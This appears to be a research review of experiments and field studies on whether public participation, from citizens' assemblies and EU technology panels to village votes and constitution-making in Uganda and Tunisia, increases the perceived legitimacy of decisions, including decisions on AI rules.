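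One group read that parliament had decided without an assembly, and another read that the assembly closely matched the adult population. The other four groups read about an unrepresentative assembly. For two of these groups, the assembly had too many university graduates, by either 5 or 20 percentage points. For the other two, it had too many people who initially disagreed with the participant, again by 5 or 20 points. Participants saw the exact figures for the assembly and the population.

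The table shows the change in perceived legitimacy compared with a decision by parliament alone, converted to a scale from 0 to 10.

| Membership of the assembly | Procedural fairness | Decision acceptance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close match to the population | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| 5 points too many graduates | +0.9 | +0.5, may be chance |
| 5 points too many people from the other side | +0.8 | +0.8 |
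| 20 points too many people from the other side | −0.1, may be chance | −0.1, may be chance |

The closely matched assembly had large effects, about 0.6 standard deviations. When parliament made the decision in the first Irish experiment, the gain from following a recommendation was only about three quarters as large for fairness and half as large for acceptance. Participants in the second experiment may have responded more strongly because the text explicitly told them that the assembly's members mirrored the population. They also remembered the story better, with 93% able to say whether an assembly had been involved, compared with 78% in the first.

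A deviation of five points roughly halved the gain in fairness and cut the gain in acceptance by at least half. This is a harsh standard, since an assembly of 100 often misses by that much by chance. A 20-point surplus of people from the other side eliminated the benefit. A 20-point surplus of graduates reduced the benefit more than a 5-point surplus did, but that difference could be due to chance. Graduates did not react noticeably differently from anyone else, so they apparently did not welcome extra graduates in the assembly.

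By this measure, graduates were overrepresented by 49 points in Lisbon. In Luxembourg, 77% of members put protecting the environment ahead of jobs and economic opportunities, compared with about half the population. That gap is larger than the one that eliminated the gain in Ireland.

In a low-trust society, journalists and opposition politicians have strong reason to look up who an assembly's members were, and a suspicious public is likely to believe the worst of what they find. Where nobody wants to discredit the assembly, the public may hardly ever learn such figures. The Irish assembly of 2016 to 2018, for example, over-represented the middle and upper classes, and the Irish media barely discussed it.

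Another experiment tested the effect of real figures of this kind on about 2,250 Luxembourg residents while the climate assembly was still meeting. Everyone read a short introduction to the assembly, and all but a comparison group then read one fact about its membership, such as the share of members who were satisfied with the government. All participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to accept the recommendations of an assembly like this one.

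On average, none of the facts made a detectable difference. The comparison group scored 6.2, and the highest score was 6.3, among people who read that Luxembourg nationals made up 53% of both the assembly and the population. But the researchers had interviewed the same people a few months earlier, so they could separate the 44% who had said they were willing to accept such an assembly's results from those who were unwilling or undecided.

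The one piece of good news, about nationality, raised acceptance among these sceptics from 5.9 to 6.4. The bad news had no effect on them, presumably because it confirmed what they already thought. The enthusiasts showed the reverse pattern, with acceptance falling when they read that the assembly had too few people with little education, too many government supporters or too many people with pro-climate views. The news about pro-climate views had a clear effect on enthusiasts who did not share those views, which fits the Irish result.

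Any single one of these findings could be a fluke. Six facts and two groups made twelve comparisons, and four were statistically significant at the usual threshold. Chance alone would produce fewer than one, so at least some of the effects are probably real. The encouraging result for sceptics depends on a single fact about nationality, in a country where almost half the population is foreign. Sceptics might care less about a fair balance of ages.

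The average effect was large in Ireland and absent in Luxembourg. Irish participants had just read about a decision they disliked, while those in Luxembourg were asked about recommendations that nobody had written yet. This difference probably arose because people examine an assembly's membership more closely after a decision goes against them. If so, organisers who test public reactions before an assembly reports will underestimate how much trouble a skewed membership can cause later.

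### Does the organiser's name help?

A government that knows people distrust it might ask a university to run the assembly. *Public trust in advisory mini-publics* (Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä, 2025) tested this in Finland with a survey of 2,992 people about a real citizens' jury. The jury's 33 members had met online for three days in April 2021 to comment on the government's climate plan, and the survey took place two months later.

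The researchers varied four parts of the description independently, which made 16 versions. The organiser was either the environment ministry or university researchers commissioned by the ministry. The text either described the jury only as 33 citizens, or added that they represented the population as well as possible by residence, age, gender and education. Half the participants read that members had received balanced information and questioned seven experts, and the other half did not. Half of each group read an excerpt from the jury's statement.

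Participants then answered six questions about their trust in the jury, which the researchers combined into a scale from 0 to 10. The organiser, the composition and the expertise made no detectable difference to this score. The excerpt raised it by about 0.3 points, or 0.17 standard deviations. On individual questions, however, the description of the membership strengthened participants' belief that the jury could represent diverse viewpoints and would influence political decisions.

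People may still care who runs an assembly. The ministry had commissioned the jury in both versions, so a Finn who distrusted the ministry had little reason to trust the second version more. Himmelroos and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of Finns trusted universities. The choice between a ministry and a university may matter more where many people think one of them is corrupt. The choice between a university and a technology company certainly could matter, since the Swiss who answered EPFL's survey trusted universities with AI far more than they trusted technology companies.

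The researchers chose an excerpt that is hard to dislike, which makes its success difficult to interpret. The jury had criticised some of the ministry's proposals, but in this passage it supported one of them, cheaper climate-friendly food, asking for incentives and lower taxes and opposing artificial price rises. The excerpt raised trust among people who did not want stronger climate action, although the effect was not measurably larger for them than for others. They may have trusted the jury more because it reasoned well, or because it opposed price rises. An excerpt that called for a meat tax would help to tell these explanations apart.

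### The European Union's technology panels

Organisers can also influence what an assembly concludes. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) accuse the organisers of two panels on digital technology of doing so. They use "citizenwashing" to mean staging public involvement to make a policy look as if it has public support. In their view, the panels made EU positions look democratic when large technology companies had already shaped them through lobbying.

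The European Commission, the EU's executive, held the first panel in 2023, where 150 citizens from across the EU discussed virtual worlds such as the metaverse. The Belgian government held the second in early 2024, where 60 Belgians discussed AI. Petit and Oleart attended every session of both. They took field notes, interviewed organisers, talked to participants, analysed the recommendations by theme and catalogued the experts by type of organisation.

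Some of their evidence concerns the question the Commission put to its panel. It asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to ask whether the EU should support them at all. Other evidence concerns the information participants received. In the first panel, they visited nine stands run mainly by creative agencies, consultancies and technology providers, and watched a three-minute promotional film by the carmaker Renault, with no opposing view. An improvisational theatre group gave comic answers to their questions alongside the experts' real ones, and one participant was still asking what the metaverse was during the final weekend.

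The AI panel began with no briefing on what AI is. Its reading and viewing list included books by the president of Microsoft and the head of Microsoft AI. More than 40 experts were involved, mostly from research, consulting and business, while trade unions and critical digital rights groups were absent. According to Petit and Oleart, the organisers thought that participants had become too critical of AI in the early sessions, and changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" this. This is the most damaging claim in the article, because organisers who change the evidence because they dislike participants' views cannot claim to be neutral.

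The results were favourable to business. Of the first panel's 23 recommendations, one mentioned binding legislation and one mentioned penalties for companies. The AI panel's texts included many concerns about risks, but their economic proposals were mostly for private investment, low taxes and partnerships between government and business.

A defender of the panels could reply that the citizens might have said the same things under other organisers. Ordinary Europeans may well want their continent to compete in AI, and there was no second panel with different experts for comparison. Petit and Oleart themselves accept that a panel needs a limited agenda and that agreement with existing policy is not a problem in itself. The AI panel also met after the EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act, their main AI law, so it could hardly have been meant to help pass it. Its organisers described the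 panel as a "message to society, not just political players".

This reply answers part of the charge. Petit and Oleart show in detail that the organisers steered the panels. Their case about the role of large technology firms is much less convincing and rests mainly on other researchers' work on lobbying over EU law. In the panel on virtual worlds, Commission staff supplied more of the expert input than companies did, and Renault is not usually considered "big tech". Petit and Oleart also started from a critical theory and, at the Belgian panel, could follow only the French-speaking groups. But the reply does not account for the change in the line-up of experts.

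Money may explain some of the steering, because a firm that depends on EU contracts has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client even without instructions. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that helped to run both panels, had lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology before the Commission chose the subject. Petit and Oleart also count at least nine research projects on deliberative democracy that the EU launched between 2023 and 2025, together worth more than €25 million.

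Petit and Oleart did not ask the wider public what it thought of the panels, which most Europeans have probably never heard of. An account like theirs could later damage perceived legitimacy if it reaches people who already suspect that assemblies are public relations.

### When the sponsor is a company

Petit and Oleart's definition of citizenwashing covers private actors too, and a company has even more control over the process than a ministry does. It can choose the question, hire the recruiter, pick the answers it likes and drop the exercise the following year. Critics of company-run participation say it becomes a substitute for accountability, which requires somebody outside the company who can demand reasons and impose a penalty. A company that has consulted a thousand people can tell a regulator that the public has already had its say, even though those people can do nothing if the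 company ignores them.

The company exercises on AI give this charge some support, since the firms kept the final decision in every case. The organisers can reply that OpenAI gave reasons for its refusals and that outsiders checked Stanford's briefing materials. One can also argue that company staff would otherwise write the rules alone, and that parliaments can still legislate.

These are good answers to an accusation of bad faith, but they do not address accountability, because a sincere company can still change its mind when the public asks for something expensive. A commitment the company cannot easily withdraw would address it, such as a contract or a law that lets an independent body set the agenda and obliges the company to respond to each recommendation. It is unclear whether a distrustful public would then accept the rules more readily. The Finnish experiment suggests that an independent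 organiser's name is not enough, at least when the sponsor stays the same.

### When AI runs the discussion

AI companies and some researchers would like AI to do much of the organising, since software can summarise thousands of comments and translate between participants at little cost. In some experiments, participants have preferred an AI system's output to a human mediator's, but they had already agreed to take part and may not represent people who would refuse.

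Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, studied whether people want to join a deliberation in the first place. In February 2025 they showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation, such as selecting participants, checking facts or summarising arguments. Each person saw six of twelve tasks, three done by AI and three by humans, assigned at random. After each one, they rated how interested they were in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

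When humans did the task, 47.4% of people were interested in taking part, compared with 40.0% when AI did it. The share who expected good quality fell from 56.9% to 47.5%. Of the 761 people who had turned down at least one AI version outright, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason and 13% said they preferred dealing with humans.

Interest fell by an average of 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, but the size of the drop depended on what people thought of AI. The modelled drop was about 0.47 points for people whose perception of AI's risks was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.13 points for those one standard deviation below. The drop was also smaller among people who saw more benefits in AI, or who thought it could develop a personality or a sense of morals. Attitudes to technology in general made no difference.

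This recruitment bias matters more for AI rules than for most subjects, because the people who stay away are those most worried about AI. An AI-run assembly on AI could match the population on age, gender and education and still have too many people who are comfortable with AI. That kind of surplus did the most damage in Ireland. If the rules turned out lenient, people who wanted strict ones could fairly say that the other side had been over-represented.

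The size of the penalty is uncertain. Participants read about single tasks rather than a deliberation run entirely by AI, and seeing human and AI versions side by side may have made the difference seem larger. Stated interest is also a poor guide to behaviour: more than 40% were interested here, but only 3% to 8% of people accept real invitations. People with more experience of AI were slightly less put off, so the penalty may shrink as more people use it. For now, an organiser who wants sceptics to attend would do better to put a human in charge and say so in the invitation.

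## Field experiments where institutions are weak or distrusted

Between 2005 and 2011, researchers ran four large experiments on public participation in Indonesia, Afghanistan, Sierra Leone and eastern Congo, none of which concerned AI. Villagers decided how to spend real money on things like roads, latrines and electricity. Three of the four countries had recently been through war, so these trials are a useful check on the mostly European scenario experiments. In Indonesia and Afghanistan, villagers who could vote on projects were more satisfied than those whose representatives or council chose at a meeting. In Sierra Leone and Congo, years of practice running local democracy did little for trust.

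### A direct vote in Indonesia

Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, worked with a government programme that paid for small infrastructure projects. Each village put forward two proposals, one from the whole village and one from its women. Normally, representatives of the village's hamlets settled on each proposal at a meeting. Anyone could attend, but on average only 48 of 2,200 villagers did, and most of them were officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of village groups.

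Olken randomly assigned 17 of 49 villages to hold a direct vote instead. All adults could vote on the general proposal, and all women on the women's proposal. Hamlets nominated projects the same way in both groups, so the groups differed mainly in who made the final choice. On average 807 people voted, 79% of those eligible.

The vote raised overall satisfaction with the programme by 13 percentage points, and the share who said the chosen project matched their wishes by 21 points. Olken also asked whether the chosen proposal was fair. The answers rose by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 6% of the scale, compared with about 15% for a referendum in the Irish scenario experiment. But the Irish experiment compared a referendum with a decision by parliament, while the Indonesian villages would otherwise have held an open meeting. Olken's question was also about the proposal itself, so it doesn't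 measure procedural fairness alone.

People in voting villages were also more likely to plan to contribute labour if the project went ahead (84%, compared with 70% in meeting villages). This is the closest the experiment came to measuring compliance, but it recorded only intentions. The share who planned to give money was four points lower in voting villages, which may be due to chance.

Much of this benefit apparently came from having a vote rather than from better projects, as procedural fairness theory predicts. For the general proposal, villages chose the same types of project either way, although the vote favoured smaller and more central hamlets. When Olken controlled for project type, location and whether the respondent's favourite had won, the effect on fairness fell only from 0.060 to 0.049.

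Men had no vote on the women's proposal. The direct vote raised women's rating of its fairness by 0.07 and men's by 0.01, which Olken sees as a sign that taking part made people satisfied. If so, this is discouraging for organisers who hope to win over the wider public, because these men lived in the same villages as the voters and still thought hardly any better of the result. However, the gap between men and women is small enough to be chance, and the men may have cared less about a project for women.

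The vote improved villagers' opinions of one decision and of the programme behind it, but it did not measurably change their approval of the village head or of the president of Indonesia.

They also answered before any project was built. A forum of representatives from several villages later decided which proposals to fund, and 28 of the 49 villages got nothing that year. Olken collected no data after those decisions. A second survey could have tested the frustration effect by comparing villagers who had voted for a road and not got it with villagers who also got no road but whose representatives had proposed one at a meeting, to see whether the first group was angrier.

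### A secret ballot in Afghanistan

Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation*, ran a similar comparison in 250 villages across ten Afghan districts, leaving out the south because it was too dangerous. Under a national aid programme, each village elected a development council and received a grant averaging about $30,000. In half of the villages, chosen at random, adults voted on projects by secret ballot. In the other half, the council chose the projects after holding an open meeting.

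The researchers surveyed about 4,500 villagers in 2009, roughly one to two years after the villages chose their projects. By then, work had started on 91% of the projects, and 19% were finished. Respondents answered four yes-or-no questions: whether they disagreed with a recent decision by the village leaders, whether they credited the leaders with economic improvements, whether they were satisfied with the leaders' work, and whether their household was better off than a year before.

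The ballot improved answers by an average of 0.084 standard deviations per question, or about four percentage points on a question that splits the village evenly. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is much smaller than the 13 points in Indonesia. One reason could be that the Indonesian survey came soon after the vote and asked about the programme, while the Afghans were judging their leaders and their own finances much later. The gap in participation between the two kinds of village was also much smaller in Afghanistan, where about 33% of adults attended the meetings and 61% voted in the referendums.

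Even so, some effect lasted a long time, which suggests that satisfaction with a vote is not just excitement about a new procedure. In Afghanistan, the satisfaction also extended to village leaders, but in Indonesia it did not. Better projects probably do not explain the satisfaction. *Direct democracy and resource allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2017), the later version of the study, reports no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot did more good on average.

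### Who controls a meeting

The Afghan meetings resembled the traditional village council, where elders and other notables discuss a matter until they reach a consensus. Beath and colleagues say such councils have great legitimacy in Afghan society. They sent monitors to about half of the villages and found that participation in the open discussions was very unequal. About half of the council members who attended spoke, compared with one in eight of the other men and one in twenty of the other women. The council had more influence than anybody else in 98% of the meetings, and in 35% it determined the choice entirely.

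This is a common route to elite capture, in which powerful local people steer a public process to serve their own interests. Before the programme started, the researchers asked male leaders, prominent women and ordinary men which project they wanted most. Their answers can be compared with the project each village chose to build first.

| Whose favourite the village built first | After a meeting | After a ballot |
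| --- | --- | --- |
| Male leaders' | 37% | 22% |
| Prominent women's | 25% | 14% |
| Ordinary men's | 33% | 26%, difference may be chance |

The ballot clearly reduced the leaders' influence, but it did not measurably bring the result closer to what ordinary men wanted. Ordinary women may have got more of what they wanted, since they cast nearly half of the votes, but the researchers could not test this because they had been unable to survey them beforehand. Many popular ideas also never reached the ballot. Villages rarely proposed schools and clinics, which were among the favourites, because they would have had to coordinate with government ministries.

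In both groups, the council drew up the list of options after consulting villagers. Of the men the monitors interviewed after they had taken part, 40% said that some important projects had not been considered, but almost all were satisfied with the process. People can be content with a vote whose options somebody else has chosen. High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a process was free of elite control, and an organiser who wants a popular exercise without losing control has a reason to let people vote but keep control of the options.

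In Indonesia, similarly, the direct vote on the women's proposals moved projects to poorer hamlets but brought the types of project closer to what village leaders preferred. Olken suggests that poorer women had more say in the vote than in the hamlet meetings that nominated the candidate projects, so they could choose a project near their homes, but it might be a road that somebody more influential had suggested.

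Leaders adapted to the vote, too. Villagers in the voting villages were 34 points more likely to report that somebody had lobbied them. One village head told Olken he had planned to use the meeting to steer a project to Hamlet Five, whose support he needed at the next election. When he learned there would be a vote, he persuaded people in Hamlet Four to back Hamlet Five's project by promising to lobby the district for a road for Hamlet Four. This is ordinary politics, and arguably an improvement, since the vote meant he had to offer Hamlet Four something.

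Deliberation without a binding vote seems more exposed to this kind of influence, at least when local leaders run it. Beath and colleagues cite an experiment by Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu in São Tomé and Príncipe, in which discussion leaders' preferences significantly affected the conclusions of deliberative meetings. Mini-publics such as citizens' assemblies use random selection and trained facilitators partly to prevent this. Village meetings have neither, so the Afghan result raises concerns about open meetings but doesn't test mini-publics.

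### Four years of practice in Sierra Leone

The Indonesian and Afghan trials changed how villages made a single round of decisions. Aid agencies have often hoped to change much more through community-driven development, in which a donor gives villages money on condition that they decide together how to use it. The donor expects this practice to make local government more open and people more trusting. The World Bank alone spent $85 billion on such programmes in the two decades to 2013.

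Casey, Glennerster and Miguel, in *Reshaping Institutions* (2012), tested a community development programme in Sierra Leone, where civil war had ended in 2002. Many scholars think the war happened partly because chiefs and politicians had excluded women and young men. The programme, called GoBifo ("Move Forward"), covered 118 of 236 villages, chosen at random. Each village received $4,667 in grants, or about $100 per household. Facilitators spent about a day a week in each village and helped set up development committees. Women and people under 35 had to have a real part in running the projects.

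The programme worked as aid. The share of villages with a bank account rose by 71 percentage points, and many more had working latrines, midwife posts and community centres. The average improvement was 0.298 standard deviations across 39 measures of project organisation, local infrastructure and economic welfare, but only 0.028, which is indistinguishable from zero, across 155 measures of how villages governed themselves and how people regarded one another.

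Researchers measured trust, one of these outcomes, by asking whether various groups could "be believed" or whether one has "to be careful" with them, and by posing hypothetical cases such as giving a neighbour money to buy goods. Across 12 questions, trust rose by 0.042 standard deviations, give or take about 0.09. The only clear change was a rise of 5.4 percentage points in the share of people who trusted non-governmental organisations and donor projects. With 12 questions, one such result could easily be chance, but if it is real, people gave the credit to those who brought the money.

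The researchers did not rely on surveys alone. After the programme had ended, they gave every village the same three opportunities and watched what happened:

- Villages received vouchers for building materials, which they could use only if they raised some money themselves. In the programme villages 52% did so, compared with 54% of the others.
- Each village had to choose between a gift of salt and a gift of batteries. About 25 women came to the average meeting and two of them spoke, with no clear difference between the groups. In two villages, the chief decided in less than a minute without asking anyone.
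- Each village received a tarpaulin to use as it liked. Five months later, the programme villages were no more likely than the others to be using it for a public purpose.

Local elites kept control of the new committees. About half of the committee chairs were chiefs or elders, both in programme villages and elsewhere. But these elites did not take much for themselves. Of the villages that had used their tarpaulin, 86% had used it for something public, such as drying rice, and less than 3% of all villages had patched one person's roof with it. Elite control is therefore different from elite capture, since a chief can dominate a decision and still make one that benefits most people. This may be why villagers saw little reason to change how they made decisions.

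The researchers registered their hypotheses and measures before analysing the follow-up survey, which makes this study unusually hard to dismiss as a selective reading of the data. They examined 334 outcomes. Chance alone would make about 17 of those look significant, enough to make a convincing case for either success or failure.

Critics replied that institutions change slowly and that four years was too short. Casey, Glennerster and colleagues went back to all 236 villages in 2016, 11 years after the programme began, and reported the results in *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023). The gains in infrastructure and economic activity had shrunk to 0.204 standard deviations, about two thirds of the original effect. The effect on institutions and social attitudes was now 0.059, small but distinguishable from zero.

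The increase from 0.028 to 0.059 might be slow progress, but it could also be chance. The second survey used fewer measures and relied on group discussions with local leaders instead of household interviews, and about half of the programme villages had received further grants by then. A reanalysis of the original data by Anderson and Magruder also found some positive short-run effects on institutions. The programme probably changed local institutions a little. Before the results were in, Casey and colleagues asked 126 experts to predict them, and Sierra Leonean policymakers were consistently more optimistic than academics.

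### The same result in eastern Congo

The Congolese programme was much larger. *Social and economic impacts of Tuungane* (Humphreys, Sanchez de la Sierra and van der Windt, 2014) evaluated work in 1,250 war-affected villages with about 1.78 million inhabitants. Aid organisations selected the villages by public lottery. They organised elections for village committees, trained people in leadership and good governance, and paid for projects that the committees chose with the population. Another paper on the programme, *Institutional Change by Imitation* (Humphreys, Sánchez de la Sierra and Van der Windt, 2017), describes the area as one from which the state has largely withdrawn.

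People knew about the projects and said they were happy with them. To find out whether the experience had changed anything else, Humphreys, Sánchez de la Sierra and Van der Windt (2019) created a separate scheme that offered $1,000 to villages inside and outside the programme and let them manage the money as they wished. The researchers then watched how each village chose who would handle the money, what it spent it on and whether anybody could account for it. *Exporting democratic practices* reports a sample of 457 villages for this test.

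On most measures the two groups behaved alike. Nearly half of the villages elected the committee that managed the $1,000, and villages that had been through the programme were no more likely to do so. The 2014 report found weak survey evidence of a rise in trust and scattered signs of economic harm. The study also tested a rule that half of the committee members had to be women. The rule put more women on the committees but did not improve attitudes to women's roles.

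These villages were not obviously badly governed before the programme. If close to half of them elect a committee without any training, villagers have less to learn from a programme that teaches them to hold elections. Humphreys and colleagues suggest that the real problems may lie in provincial or national government, where a village programme has no influence. They also doubt that training and a good example can shift power while chiefs keep their land, money and position. The programme was also huge, but it spent little per person.

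The results from Congo and Sierra Leone fit a wider pattern. The 2023 follow-up in Sierra Leone cites a 2018 meta-analysis by Casey, which found that programmes of this kind deliver infrastructure but have little discernible short-run effect on institutions.

### Why the votes did better

The main features of the four trials are easier to compare side by side.

| | Indonesia | Afghanistan | Sierra Leone | Eastern Congo |
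| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Villages | 49 | 250 | 236 | 457 in the $1,000 test |
| Comparison | Direct vote or meeting | Secret ballot or meeting | Programme or nothing | Programme or nothing |
| Time of survey | Before funding | One to two years after the choice | End of programme, then 11 years after launch | After the programme's first phase |
| Main result | Satisfaction with the programme up 13 points | Views of leaders and the economy up 0.084 standard deviations | Institutions up 0.028 standard deviations, may be chance | Little change in behaviour |
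| Trust | Not measured | Not measured | Up 0.042 standard deviations, may be chance | Weak evidence of a rise |

All four experiments took place in villages and gave villagers a real decision to make, so neither local scale nor a real decision can explain the difference. Visible results don't explain it either. The Indonesians were already more satisfied before they saw any results, while people in Sierra Leone saw new latrines and midwife posts and hardly became more trusting.

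Following through on what participants decide may be necessary for building trust, but it may not be enough. The programmes in Sierra Leone and Congo did follow through, and the gains in trust were tiny or doubtful. These results complicate a popular view among practitioners that participation builds trust when governments engage people meaningfully and follow through. Josh Lerner, whose organisation promotes participatory democracy, takes this view in Accountability Lab's *Interview with Josh Lerner, Co-Executive Director, People Powered* (2026). He advises governments to show results within a year or two, because people who vote for a playground and wait five years for it become frustrated. This is sensible advice, since broken promises may well do damage.

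Lerner also says that local participation does not automatically lead to trust in national institutions. The Indonesian results support him and extend his point to local leaders, since approval did not rise even for the village head.

The results most likely differ because the researchers measured different things. Olken asked mainly about the programme and the project that villagers had just voted on. Casey and colleagues asked whether people trusted their neighbours and leaders, and observed how villages behaved in situations unrelated to the original projects. Improving someone's opinion of one decision is much easier than changing how much they trust people in general. In Congo, villagers liked the projects but went on governing themselves as before. In the Belgian scenario experiment, the effects on fairness and acceptance were likewise larger than those on trust.

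Afghanistan fits this explanation less well, because the ballot there improved opinions of village leaders. This might be because the ballot took a decision away from leaders who would otherwise have dominated it, whereas the committees in Sierra Leone left the chiefs' power intact. Some of the difference between the two countries may also be noise, since the margin of error for the Sierra Leone trust result, about −0.05 to +0.13 standard deviations, includes the Afghan effect of 0.084. The two studies show that any effect of a ballot or a programme on such broad attitudes is small, but they do not show that only the ballot builds goodwill.

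### How distrustful the villages were

Three of the four places had recently been at war, and Indonesia had emerged from dictatorship in 1998, so all four may have been low-trust societies. For Indonesia and Afghanistan, this is an assumption, because Olken measured approval of leaders and Beath and colleagues measured satisfaction with them, but neither measured trust. The Sierra Leone and Congo studies measured trust to see whether the programmes had worked, not to compare distrustful villages with trusting ones.

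Some of the evidence suggests that people largely trusted these particular processes. After the Afghan ballots, 99% of the men interviewed believed that the result would determine what got built, compared with 93% after the meetings. Foreign donors provided the money, non-governmental organisations ran the process, and in 98% of the monitored referendums officials announced the result as soon as they had counted the votes. Villagers could therefore believe in the vote without having much faith in the Afghan state. A distrusted government that runs its own exercise, with no outside body holding the money, would probably find it harder to persuade people that their answers count.

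Two of the studies tested whether effects varied with village conditions that bear on distrust. In Sierra Leone, the effects did not vary with how badly a village had suffered in the war. In Indonesia, Olken compared villages by the share of people who had felt, before the vote, that the programme listened to them. The vote would raise perceived fairness by an estimated 0.04 more in a village where everybody had felt heard than in one where nobody had. If distrust strengthens the effect of participation, the difference should run in the opposite direction. But the margin of error is about 0.17 either way, and the average effect was only 0.06, so the estimate is far too imprecise to show whether distrust strengthens or weakens the effect.

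The vote's effect varied more clearly with poverty. It raised perceived fairness by 0.13 in a poorer village (at the tenth percentile of household spending) and not at all in one of the richer ones. Olken tested seven village characteristics, so one could stand out by chance, but the differences by wealth were in the same direction for all nine outcomes. Poorer villagers may have had less influence over the meetings and so more to gain from a vote. However, the effect did not vary consistently with education or feeling ignored, which one might expect to be related to influence over the meetings.

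## Public participation in writing constitutions

People who comment on a draft constitution rarely find out whether they changed the text, whereas villagers who vote for a road can later see whether it was built. AI behaviour rules are like constitutions in this respect. They are also general and meant to last, and hardly anyone can recognise their own contribution once an organiser has merged and reworded them all, as Anthropic's researchers did for their publicly sourced constitution. But a constitution creates an authority that everyone in a country has to obey, while a company's rules govern its own products, which people can often refuse to use. A new constitution also usually needs the approval of voters or their representatives, while a company can rewrite its rules whenever it likes.

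Hirschl and Hudson, in *A Fair Process Matters*, note that nearly every successful constitutional reform of the past quarter century has included broad public participation, although public comments seldom change the text much. Reformers still expect participation to build support for the result.

### Uganda

Uganda involved its public on an unusual scale. From 1988 to 1992, a constitutional commission held seminars across the country and collected 25,547 submissions, including student essays and memoranda from local councils. Voters then elected a Constituent Assembly, which debated for 16 months before adopting the constitution in 1995. The commission had rejected a proposal to survey a representative sample instead of collecting submissions. Its chairman, Benjamin Odoki, accepted that volunteers' views would be less representative, but he thought it more important for people to debate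 the issues and write in their own words. He expected them to be loyal to a constitution they had helped to make.

The political scientist Devra Moehler tested that expectation in *Public Participation and Support for the Constitution in Uganda*. In early 2001 she surveyed 820 people in 11 of the country's 45 districts. She asked whether they had taken part in any of six activities, such as attending a seminar, contributing to a memorandum or voting for the assembly. On average, they had taken part in one and a half. She also asked whether the constitution included their views, whether it expressed Ugandans' values, whether people should obey it even if they disagreed with it, and whether the country should keep it. She combined these four answers into an index of support from 0 to 4.

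Ugandans supported their constitution more than people in any of the seven other African countries for which Moehler had comparable data. But participants supported it hardly more than non-participants. After she controlled for factors such as education, wealth and interest in public affairs, support was an estimated 0.30 points higher among people who took part in all six activities than among those who took part in none. That difference is about 7% of the scale and could be due to chance. Even this estimate leaves out three very active participants who gave the constitution the lowest possible score.

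Where people lived mattered more. Residents of Lira, where the opposition was strong, scored 0.47 points lower than otherwise similar people in the more favourable districts. Moehler attributes this to local leaders, whom people relied on because few could judge the constitution for themselves. Only 19% had ever seen it, and 11% had read any of it. In Mpigi, a man called the constitution biased because his delegate had come home saying the government side had beaten him unfairly. In Bushenyi, a headmaster said that everyone had had a chance to contribute and that the delegates had worked from the people's views.

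The critics had grounds for calling the process unfair. Tripp reports in *The Politics of Constitution Making in Uganda* that the government barred parties from running candidates for the assembly and filled the commission almost entirely with its own supporters. Leaders of the ruling movement vetted many local memoranda before the commission saw them. A delegate who told constituents that the process was unfair may have been giving them accurate information.

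Comparing participants with non-participants would also miss the consultation's effect if it raised support equally among those who took part and those who only heard about it. Uganda's high overall support fits that possibility. Moehler thinks the weakness of the opposition explains the high support better, because support was low in some places where many people had taken part.

### More democratic and less trusting

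Moehler used the same survey to study trust in her chapter *Participatory Constitution Making in Uganda*. Each extra activity people took part in was associated with a rise of 0.14 points in her measure of democratic attitudes, give or take 0.10, and a fall of 0.22 points in trust in institutions, give or take 0.24. People whose participation was one standard deviation higher were 0.23 standard deviations more democratic in outlook and 0.34 less trusting. The estimated fall in trust is larger but less certain, and the true effect could be zero. Moehler calls people who combined democratic attitudes with low trust "distrusting democrats".

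Her explanation is that participation raised people's expectations of government and also taught them more about how their own government behaved. To test this, she estimated how the link between political knowledge and trust varied with a person's attitude to democracy:

change in trust per point of knowledge = 0.08 − 0.04 × democratic attitudes

Greater knowledge was associated with less trust among committed democrats and, if anything, slightly more trust among people who cared little for democracy. One active participant said he distrusted the courts because they did not follow the law and a person without money could not win a case. His disillusionment differs from the frustration effect because it did not depend on having his own proposal rejected. The interaction between knowledge and commitment to democracy is only borderline significant, so the survey gives the explanation modest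 support.

It is also hard to establish cause and effect from a single survey. People who already distrusted the government had a good reason to attend meetings and argue for limits on its power. Moehler tried to allow for this with a two-stage method, which uses people's circumstances to predict how much they took part, then relates that predicted participation to trust. This works only if those circumstances do not affect trust in some other way. She found that people took part mainly because leaders drew them in, and the same leaders may well have told them what to think of the government.

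Memory is also a problem, because some of the activities had taken place more than a decade earlier. When Moehler asked an open question about how people had taken part, 70% mentioned nothing, but 65% remembered at least one activity when she listed all six.

Moehler welcomes the distrust, because people who know their government's failings are better able to hold it to account. Later events suggest the distrust was justified. Tripp writes that it was widely acknowledged that 70% of members of parliament took bribes to give President Yoweri Museveni the votes he needed to run for a third term. Organisers who want participation to produce trust should therefore consider what participants will learn, since a good process may help people notice if the institution behaves badly.

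### Tunisia

Tunisians who took part in the process that produced their 2014 constitution were more likely to support it than those who did not. An elected assembly adopted it in January 2014, three years after a revolution, and the drafting had involved public meetings, campaigns and protests. Maboudi and Nadi (2022), in *From Public Participation to Constitutional Legitimacy*, analysed a 2014 survey of 1,220 Tunisians, 53% of whom supported the constitution. People who had actively tried to influence it were more supportive than those who had been involved only passively. Maboudi and Nadi argue that participation taught people what the constitution said, and that this knowledge made them more favourable to it.

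Self-selection could produce the same pattern. Two thirds of respondents counted as participants, because the definition included voting in the assembly election and following the news. People who were pleased with the country's direction would have been more likely to do both, and to approve of the constitution. Only 5% of respondents (about 60 people) had worked to influence the constitution and 6% (about 75) had attended a meeting about it, and they may well have been enthusiasts from the start. Respondents' knowledge of the constitution does not settle the matter either, since supporters have more reason to learn what it says.

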